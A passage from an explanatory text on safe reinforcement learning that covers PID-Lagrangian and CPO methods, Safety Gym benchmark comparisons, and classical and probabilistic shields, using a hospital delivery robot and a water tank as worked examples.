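$$\Delta_k = \hat J_{C,k} - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\, \hat J_{C,k} - \hat J_{C,k-1}).$$

The *proportional* term $K_P\,\Delta_k$ depends only on the present excess, so the price starts to fall as soon as the cost does. In the simple model it adds friction:

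$$\ddot e = -bK_P\,\dot e - bK_I\,e.$$

With the same values as before and $K_P = 0.2$, the excess returns to zero without oscillating. The integral term is still necessary because, with the proportional term alone, the multiplier would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit, and the cost would rise again. The *derivative* term $K_D\,\partial_k$ raises the multiplier whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit, but never lowers it when the cost falls. This can slow the approach to the limit and prevent an overshoot.

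Stooke and colleagues measured the effect by adding up the excess cost over all training updates. In four environments, the proportional term reduced this total for all learning rates $K_I$ below 0.1. In the environment they examined most closely, it also gave high returns at levels of violation that the plain method could not match.

They also addressed the problem in the urgent blood samples example, where larger rewards require a larger multiplier, which a controller with unchanged settings takes far longer to reach. They multiply the cost part of each update by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. (A gradient points in the direction in the space of network weights in which a quantity rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.) With this change, learning in one environment was nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by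 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method aims to meet the limit at the end of training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to meet it as well. The difficulty is that the algorithm must predict the cost of a policy that the robot has not yet tried. An exact formula exists:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

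Here $A_C^{\pi}$ is the cost advantage under the old policy $\pi$, and $d^{\pi'}$ gives the frequencies with which the new policy $\pi'$ visits each state. The robot has data only on the states that the old policy visits, so CPO uses those frequencies instead. This is a good approximation if the two policies are similar. Each update then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

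subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The quantity to maximise is the *surrogate objective*, which stands in for the true gain in return. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within $\delta$ of the current one form the *trust region*. CPO takes this idea from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm without cost limits.

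A network has thousands of weights or more, so CPO simplifies the problem again. For a small change $x$ in the weights, it treats reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic:

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the current excess over the limit (negative if the policy is within it), and $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows. With one cost limit, this problem has an explicit solution, which includes the Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit for this update. CPO then uses the batch of data to estimate the cost and divergence after the proposed change, and shortens the change until both are acceptable.

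Sometimes the excess is so large that no change within the trust region can remove it. This happens when $c$ is greater than $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}$, the largest reduction in cost that the linear model allows. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as much as the trust region permits:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

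The two-route problem shows both cases. The only parameter is $p$, the probability of the short route, and the limit of 0.1 collisions allows $p$ up to 0.5. Starting at $p = 0.3$ with $\delta = 0.01$, the trust region lets $p$ rise to 0.365 and then to 0.433. The third update could go slightly past 0.5, but the cost constraint stops it at 0.5. A robot that starts at $p = 0.9$ has to reduce $p$ by 0.4, but the first update can reduce it by only 0.042. The robot exceeds the limit throughout six recovery steps and reaches it on the seventh update.

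### What the worst-case bound is worth

In the two-route problem the predictions are exact, because there is only one decision and the policy cannot affect which state the robot meets. In a longer run, an early change in behaviour leads to different states later. Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy produced by the CPO update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

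$\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from acting once under the new policy and then returning to the old one. The rest of the formula comes from the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. If their action probabilities differ by an average of $D$ (half the sum of the absolute differences), their visit frequencies differ by at most $2\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Each unit of this difference shifts the predicted cost by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The trust region keeps $D$ below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and multiplying the two limits with this value for $D$ gives the bound.

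With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound allows a policy that does harm at every step. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the permitted excess is about 563 and the largest possible cost is 200.

Lowering the permitted excess from 140 to 1 would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Step length is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so each step would be about 140 times shorter. Even an excess of 1 would be considerable, because a common benchmark limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted cost of only about 2.5 if the unsafe steps are evenly spread.

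The value of $\epsilon$ may be smaller than 0.1 when the policy changes little, but nobody can choose or measure it because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot never visited. The trust region limits only the average change, so the policy may still change a lot in rare states. The theorem also assumes exact expectations and an exact solution, which the practical algorithm does not have.

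The result shows that the error vanishes as the updates get smaller and does not build up from one update to the next. That is a good reason to try the method, but a hospital cannot get a usable figure for the number of collisions from it, so the evidence that CPO keeps to a limit has to come from experiments.

Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it during training. For example, a four-legged robot was roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

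In most of these tests, a second network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO added this prediction to the cost. This made the limit stricter and gave earlier warning. Without the prediction, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

### Safety Gym

In 2019 the OpenAI benchmark Safety Gym gave the opposite result. Its three simulated robots are Point, which moves in a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. The three tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, and push a box to a series of targets. Dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects are in the way, and the layout changes at the start of every run. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments with costs. A run has 1,000 steps, each step costs 1 if the robot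 does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per run.

The Point and Car robots were trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as a share of the result for PPO without a limit. The excess is how far the final policy's cost is above the limit, and the cost rate covers all of training.

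| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit in almost every environment, while CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the 2017 paper, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, was also a joint first author of the benchmark. They attribute CPO's failure to its approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They left out the network that predicted unsafe states, which may have put CPO at a disadvantage.

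Which method is better depends on how much weight the limit has. The benchmark ranks any policy that meets the limit above any that breaks it, so CPO's much higher return does not count. The Lagrangian methods gave up much of their return to comply, and with Doggo they scored 0% and 5% of the unrestricted return. Doggo could learn to walk without a limit, and the simpler robots could learn to be safe, but no method taught Doggo to do its tasks safely.

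### Newer algorithms and benchmarks

Researchers have since changed both methods. Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit according to the same approximations. C-TRPO, from 2025, changes the shape of the trust region instead. Its measure of distance includes a term for the expected cost, which is meant to keep unsafe policies out of the region. On the Lagrangian side, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add an immediate correction to the multiplier whenever the policy exceeds the limit:

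$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the excess, $\nabla g$ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The correction resembles the proportional term of a PID controller, but it is weaker when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the weights, to avoid overshooting.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark that includes navigation tasks like those of Safety Gym and adds running tasks with a cost for excessive speed. They took the implementations of existing methods from OmniSafe, a shared software library. The cost limit was again 25, and each algorithm had five random seeds and 10 million training steps. The table shows the average return at the end of training for the four navigation tasks, with the cost in brackets.

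| Algorithm | PointGoal | PointButton | CarGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.78 (22.0) | 9.05 (24.1) | 27.70 (26.8) | 0.52 (25.8) |
| PPO with PID | 6.36 (25.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 6.23 (24.6) | −1.36 (32.7) |
| CPO | 22.58 (26.9) | 7.02 (25.0) | 26.67 (27.4) | 0.85 (33.3) |
| C-TRPO | 19.34 (24.8) | 6.50 (28.9) | 23.07 (28.3) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| CSPO | 23.79 (23.7) | 10.15 (24.4) | 27.11 (24.0) | 0.70 (23.4) |

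PPO-Lagrangian and CPO perform more similarly here than in 2019. CPO exceeds the cost limit on three of the four tasks, but only by about 2 on the two Goal tasks, where its return is similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. On the running task Ant, both meet the limit with nearly equal returns.

The PID results are surprising after the 2020 paper by Stooke and colleagues. With the PID controller, the policy loses most of its return on three navigation tasks, but on the running task HalfCheetah it meets the cost limit with a return of 2,798, compared with 1,841 for PPO-Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues used a different network, with a memory of past observations, and tuned the controller by hand, so its advantage may not carry over to standard settings.

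CSPO had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but its inventors ran the comparison and chose one value of $\alpha$ for navigation and another for running. On HalfCheetah, an older method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO had 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues also note that the correction needs accurate cost gradients, and that these are noisy when costs are sparse. This is a serious limitation for a delivery robot, because collisions with people should be very rare.

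Other recent comparisons do not agree on a ranking. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims at hard constraints, also uses Safety-Gymnasium but measures the probability of safe behaviour as well as the average cost. It reports that PPO-Lagrangian often had poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO, C-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safer on some of the harder tasks, but often with negative rewards. No method, including the paper's own, was close to perfectly safe on those tasks.

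*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports more success with diffusion policies, which produce a command by gradually removing noise from a random one. It adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, and the resulting policies met the cost limit on every task tested. Both results are possible because a policy can keep its average cost below a generous limit and still do some harm in most runs.

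### The harm done during training

Apart from the cost rate, the scores so far describe the policy at the end of training. A robot that learns in a real corridor also does harm during training. In the 2026 comparison, PPO-Lagrangian finished PointGoal with an average cost of 22, which is within the limit, but Belouadah and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit in about 112 of the 500 training epochs. CSPO exceeded it in about 66. Each epoch is 20,000 steps, or 20 full runs.

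They also measured how long each violation lasted. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian took about seven epochs to return to the limit and CSPO took about three. Seven epochs are about 140,000 steps, so a physical robot receiving ten commands a second would exceed its limit for nearly four hours at a time.

Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, PID control shortened the average violation on seven of the nine tasks but increased the number of epochs above the limit, also on seven. The number probably rose because the controller holds the cost near the limit, where noise in the average of 20 runs often pushes it over. Designers who want fewer violations could train with a lower limit than the one they need.

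Sootla and colleagues had already found no significant difference between PID control and a plain TRPO-Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In their Car Goal environment, the mean cost per run during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it. But the worst 1% of runs had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 without it. Their own method, which gives the robot a budget of harm, had a mean cost of 0.22 and a cost of zero in at least 99% of training runs. Its return was about 5% lower than that of a policy with no limit.

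*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training and in use. Even a robot that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per run would take 250,000 unsafe steps over a Safety Gym experiment of 10 million steps. A lower cost limit would reduce that number, but Ray and colleagues see a fundamental bound on how far it can fall for algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, without a model or stored data.

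## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield, unlike a cost limit, can block a harmful command before the robot has ever tried it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. The designer supplies a safety rule and a coarse model of what can happen, and an algorithm computes the shield from them before training starts.

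### A safety rule for a water tank

The main example is a hot water tank, small enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the level in an unknown way, so the controller has to learn which levels need little energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

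The designer writes these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big)$$

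$$\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\text{open}\big).$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

This is a *safety* rule in the technical sense, because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Reach the ward within 30 minutes" is also a safety rule, because after 30 minutes it is clear whether the robot has broken it. "Reach the ward eventually" is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), describes a partial remedy for such goals. The shield can keep the robot out of states from which it could no longer reach the goal, for example because its battery is too low. This guarantees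 arrival only under extra assumptions, such as the learner eventually trying every allowed action.

### From the rule to a game

A standard algorithm translates the rule into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the water level and the valve position at every step. If the rule is broken, the automaton enters an error state. Otherwise it tracks only how long the valve has been in its present position, which takes six states: open for one second, two, or three or more, and the same for closed. The automaton treats any level below 1 litre or above 99 as an error, leaving a one-litre margin at each end.

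The model of the tank is a second automaton with 100 states, one for each litre. If the valve is open, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres per step. If it is closed, the level can stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, because energy use does not affect safety.

Pairing each of the six rule states with each of the 100 levels gives 600 states. One more state represents a broken rule, and another represents any event that the model excludes, for a total of 602. These states are the positions of a game between the controller and its environment. At each step the controller sets the valve and the environment determines the flow. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule. The game takes every possible flow into account without assuming that the water flow is hostile.

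### Solving the game

A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation from there, whatever the controller does. To find these states, an algorithm starts with the set $D_0$ of states that already break the rule, and works backwards:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, g : \text{for every action } a, \text{ some } g' \in T(g,a) \text{ lies in } D_k \,\}.$$

Here $T(g,a)$ is the set of states that can follow when the controller takes action $a$ in state $g$. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing new. The remaining states are the *winning region* $W$, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to stay inside it:

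$$\text{allowed}(g) = \{\, a : T(g,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

A program can do this by keeping a list of allowed actions for each state. Whenever it finds a dangerous state, it deletes every listed action that might lead there. If a state's list becomes empty, that state is dangerous too. The program deletes each action from a given list at most once, so its running time grows only linearly with the size of the game.

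For the tank, the computation at low water levels goes as follows:

1. Suppose the tank holds between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds. The valve must stay closed for a third second, and the level may fall below 1. This state is dangerous.
2. Suppose it holds between 2 and 3 litres and the valve has been closed for one second. The valve must stay closed, which may lead to the state in step 1. This state is dangerous too.
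3. Suppose it holds between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open for at least three seconds. Closing it may lead to the state in step 2, so the algorithm deletes this action. The valve can still stay open, so the state is not dangerous.

Simple arithmetic gives the same limits. Once the controller closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out. The level must not fall below 1 litre, so the controller may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. Once it opens the valve, it must keep it open for three seconds, during which the level may rise by $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres. The level must not exceed 99 litres, so the controller may open the valve only at 93 litres or less. Leaving the valve where it is commits the controller for only one more second, so the limits are looser.

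| Valve position for the last three seconds or more | Action | Largest possible change | Allowed if the level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | +6 litres | at most 93 |
| Closed | Stay closed | −1 litre | at least 2 |
| Open | Close | −3 litres | at least 4 |
| Open | Stay open | +2 litres | at most 97 |

If the level falls below 2 litres, the shield therefore opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Similarly, a delivery robot that needs several steps to stop would have to brake well before it reaches a trolley. The designer writes only the rule against collisions, and the algorithm works out when to brake.

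### Pre-shields and post-shields

A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from at every step. The learning algorithm has to be able to use such a list, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that PPO and deep Q-learning both have versions that can. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

A *post-shield* lets the learner choose an action and replaces it if it is forbidden. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be changed. The designer has to decide what the replacement should be. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions a fixed action such as braking, the allowed action with the lowest risk, and the allowed action with the highest estimated value. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the learner rank several actions by preference. The shield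 then takes the first safe one, and chooses an action itself only if all of them are unsafe.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a post-shield that intervenes only when the robot is about to do something unsafe may make it oscillate at the edge of the safe region. In the corridor, for example, the policy might repeatedly steer the robot towards the trolley and the shield steer it away.

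### What to tell the learner

Suppose the delivery robot proposes to overtake, but the post-shield makes it brake. The reward that follows is a result of braking, and Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting it to braking. This leaves open what the robot should learn about overtaking. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- The learner gives overtaking the same reward as braking. In this state, the two actions then seem equally good, and the final policy may well propose to overtake. This does no harm as long as the shield turns every such proposal into braking.
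- The learner gives overtaking a penalty. It then tends to avoid proposing it, but there is no guarantee that the final policy never will.

In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. The same applies to a pre-shield, because a learner that has never tried the forbidden actions has no data to teach it to avoid them.

Experiments with the penalty have had mixed results. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path, but Krasowski and colleagues had better results with a penalty.

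Krasowski and colleagues also found that training suffered when the learner recorded the replacement as if it had chosen that action itself. A possible reason is that the replacement is often an action the policy would rarely choose, while PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy. They therefore recommend recording the replacement only with *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* generally advises that the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, should learn from the action the robot actually carried out. The benchmark is a reason to test this advice before relying on it with PPO.

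### Three guarantees and their assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, interferes as little as possible, and preserves the convergence of the learning algorithm.

We can prove by induction that the shield is correct. The robot starts in the winning region. From every state in this region, at least one action is certain to keep the robot there, and the shield allows only such actions. The robot therefore never breaks the rule and never runs out of allowed actions. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm, so this holds from the first step of training, however poor the policy is.

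If the starting state is not in the winning region, no shield can guarantee safety, and the designer has to weaken the rule. The proof also requires the model to include everything the environment can do. Suppose a pipe bursts and 3 litres flow out every second. If the controller has just closed the valve at 4 litres, which the shield allows, the tank runs dry within two seconds.

In the game, an event that the model excludes leads to the 602nd state, which counts as a win for the controller. Without this convention, the controller would have to stay safe in situations that the designer considers impossible, and there might be no winning region. The convention also means that the guarantee ends at the first such event, after which the shield may allow any action. The robot can detect this from the shield's state, so a designer can program it to brake or call for help.

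The shield also depends on correct observations. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that it can keep a robot out of states marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. If a delivery robot's camera misses a person, the shield calculates the allowed actions for an empty corridor.

*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if every other correct shield would have to block it too. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation within a finite number of steps after that action, using only moves that the model allows. Suppose each of these allowed moves has a positive probability, which is consistent with the model and everything the robot has observed so far. Taking the action then leaves a positive probability of a violation, whatever the robot does afterwards. A shield that has to work in every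 environment that fits the model must therefore block the action.

The shield's interference is minimal only for the given model. If the outflow never actually exceeds half a litre per second, closing the valve at 2.5 litres would be safe, but the shield blocks it below 4 litres. The shield also treats a one-in-a-million event the same as a likely one, which is why the next section turns to probabilistic shields.

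The convergence proof treats the shield as part of the environment. The two together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges in every such process also converges here. This requires the learner to observe the state of the shield. In the tank, for example, its observations must include the time since the valve last moved, because this affects what a command to close the valve will do. The rule for choosing replacement actions must also stay the same throughout training. It may be a random choice among the safe actions, but only with fixed probabilities.

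The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows. If the model is too cautious, that policy may be worse than the best policy that is actually safe. Many neural-network methods have no general guarantee of convergence, so the convergence result is of little practical use for them.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated settings. They included grid worlds where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order, a driving task where a car had to go clockwise around a block, and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers.

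| Setting | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Do not hit a wall, and do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid | Do not hit a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, but only one variant found the best path |
| Car | Do not hit a wall | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
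| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early with no divers on board | Not given | No violations, same performance |
| Water tank | The rule above | Under 1 s | Same optimal policy, found much sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9×9 grid, a robot trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward. The 2018 version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues replaces *Seaquest* with a maze similar to *Pacman*. The shield for the maze took less than seven seconds to compute, and with it the player cleared the maze on every attempt, including the first.

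Ranking actions also speeds up learning. If the learner ranks three actions and the shield rejects them all, the learner can update its estimates for all three and for the shield's replacement after a single step.

The car example shows that a shield can work with a coarse model. The shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's exact position. A warning at 60 pixels left plenty of room because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step. At the maximum rate, a quarter turn took 12 steps and brought the car only about 23 pixels closer to a wall ahead.

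The assumptions were easy to satisfy in all these settings. In the grid worlds the model was exact. In *Seaquest* the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. A robot in a corridor has no such source. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without some model one cannot know which actions are unsafe in which states.

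The review by Koenighofer and colleagues includes a newer demonstration with PPO, in which a simulated drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone flies in the same area. The model assumes that the second drone tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however it flies. Over five runs, the shielded drone never collided. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took many times longer, since much of what it had to learn was the avoidance that the shield already provided.

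Shields do not always help. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that blocking actions can slow exploration, and that experiencing unsafe states sometimes helps a learner generalise.

### Speed, acceleration and jerk

In a simple grid world, the robot moves one cell at a time and can stop at once. A real robot has momentum, so its position alone does not determine whether it is safe. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked and lethal at high speed. They construct shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. If $s_t$ is the position at step $t$ and each step takes one unit of time, then

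$$v_t = s_t - s_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}, \qquad j_t = s_t - 3s_{t-1} + 3s_{t-2} - s_{t-3}.$$

A limit on jerk therefore constrains four successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that the shield can be built from a game whose states each record only the last three positions, rather than all four, because the fourth is the one that the next action leads to. In general, a limit on the $k$-th derivative requires the last $k$ positions, and they construct games in which a shorter memory is not enough.

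Even so, the number of sequences could be very large. One test uses a grid of 41 by 41 positions, which gives nearly five billion sequences of three positions. But a vehicle can move at most five cells in each direction per step, so each position has at most 36 successors and no more than about 2.2 million sequences can occur. Another method reduces the work further by solving the game in stages. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall, then the safe combinations of position and speed, and so on. Each stage considers only what the previous stage found safe.

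On a laptop, the obvious method took 39.7 seconds for this grid, with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. The method with the shorter memory took 1.9 seconds, and solving in stages took 1.4. On a grid of 21 by 21 positions with limits on the first five derivatives, the times were 52.8, 8.1 and 2.5 seconds, and the memory required fell from 4.7 gigabytes to 0.13. Solving in stages helps only if the early stages rule out many states. In the hardest test, all three methods exceeded the one-minute limit.

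In simulation, vehicles with limits on higher derivatives avoided high speeds and sharp turns, so they took longer to finish. All of this work still uses a grid with fewer cells than a detailed map of a hospital floor would need.

### What current tools make practical

For years, adding a shield to a learning experiment took a lot of specialist work. Tempest, a program that computes shields, produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their learning software by hand. They also had to write the model in PRISM, a modelling language that many reinforcement learning researchers do not know.

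TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. A user can now compute a shield in a few lines of code and apply it before or after the learner chooses an action. The user must also supply a function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model, unless the environment comes from MiniGridSafe, the accompanying collection of grid worlds. For these, the software generates the model automatically.

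In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled the grid. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. Both results are averages over five runs. The model is certain to match the environment in this test because the software derives one from the other. For a real corridor, someone has to build the model and check that it leaves nothing out.

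The other obstacle is the size of the model. With two pedestrians, the corridor map from earlier has a billion states. According to the review by Koenighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states, partly because designers can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the robot's destination. TempestPy, however, has to store every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to remove this restriction and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator.

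Some researchers avoid the grid and write temporal-logic rules directly about continuous quantities such as distance and speed. No algorithm can decide for every such rule whether any controller can satisfy it. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore uses a restricted logic in which values from different time steps cannot be compared directly, and finds that designers can sometimes still express realistic motion in it. Continuous commands also complicate pre-shields, because the allowed commands no longer form a finite list. Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general method for this case unless the safe commands roughly form a box, with a separate range for each component of the command.

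## Shields when outcomes are random or the model is uncertain

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however small the chance. If the delivery robot's brakes fail once in a million steps, almost any movement near a person could end in a collision, so the shield may block nearly everything. Koenighofer and colleagues argue that a model without sensor and actuator failures is too optimistic, but one in which they can occur at any moment is too pessimistic to be useful. The alternative is to give each failure a probability and limit the chance of a violation.

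This limit has to apply to a fixed period. If each command has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a robot that receives ten commands a second has a 3.5% chance of failing within an hour and is almost certain to fail within a year. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore count only violations within the next $h$ steps, where $h$ might cover the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

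### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. Let $\text{val}_s(a)$ be the probability of a violation within the horizon if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the *δ-shield* allows the actions

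$$\{\, a : \delta \cdot \text{val}_s(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{val}_s(a') \,\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$ it allows actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk, so the limit is 2% if the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 40% if that risk is 20%. The shield always allows at least one action.

When some action has no risk, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, so for any positive $\delta$ the shield blocks every action with any risk, as a classical shield does. An additive version avoids this by allowing a fixed amount of extra risk.

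Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on *Pac-Man*. They observed the ghosts in small mazes to estimate how ghosts move, then calculated the risk of each action over the next ten steps. They left the dots that Pac-Man collects out of the model, which reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield for the largest maze still took about six hours to compute on a single processor.

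Over 300 training games, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although it scored much better with the shield. Ten steps of lookahead were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a fork-lift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

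### How small risks add up

A δ-shield checks one step at a time, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the delivery robot must pass three doorways. At each of the first two, it can slow down and avoid all risk, or keep its speed and accept a 10% chance of a collision. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. A run ends at the first collision, and the hospital's limit is a 20% chance of a collision per run.

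The robot's total risk is 10% if it slows down twice, 19% if it slows down once, and 27.1% if it never slows down. At the first doorway, keeping its speed has a value of 19%, because the definition assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The safest action has a value of 10%, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the robot to keep its speed. Neither value has changed at the second doorway, so the shield allows it again. The robot can therefore exceed the limit even though the shield allowed every step. With nine optional doorways before the unavoidable one, the total risk could reach 65%.

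Koenighofer and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a relative one, and allow any action after which the robot could still stay within it. The same thing happens, because 19% is below the 20% limit at both doorways. They accept this weakness, since the alternative is to block actions because of earlier risks, even if nothing went wrong.

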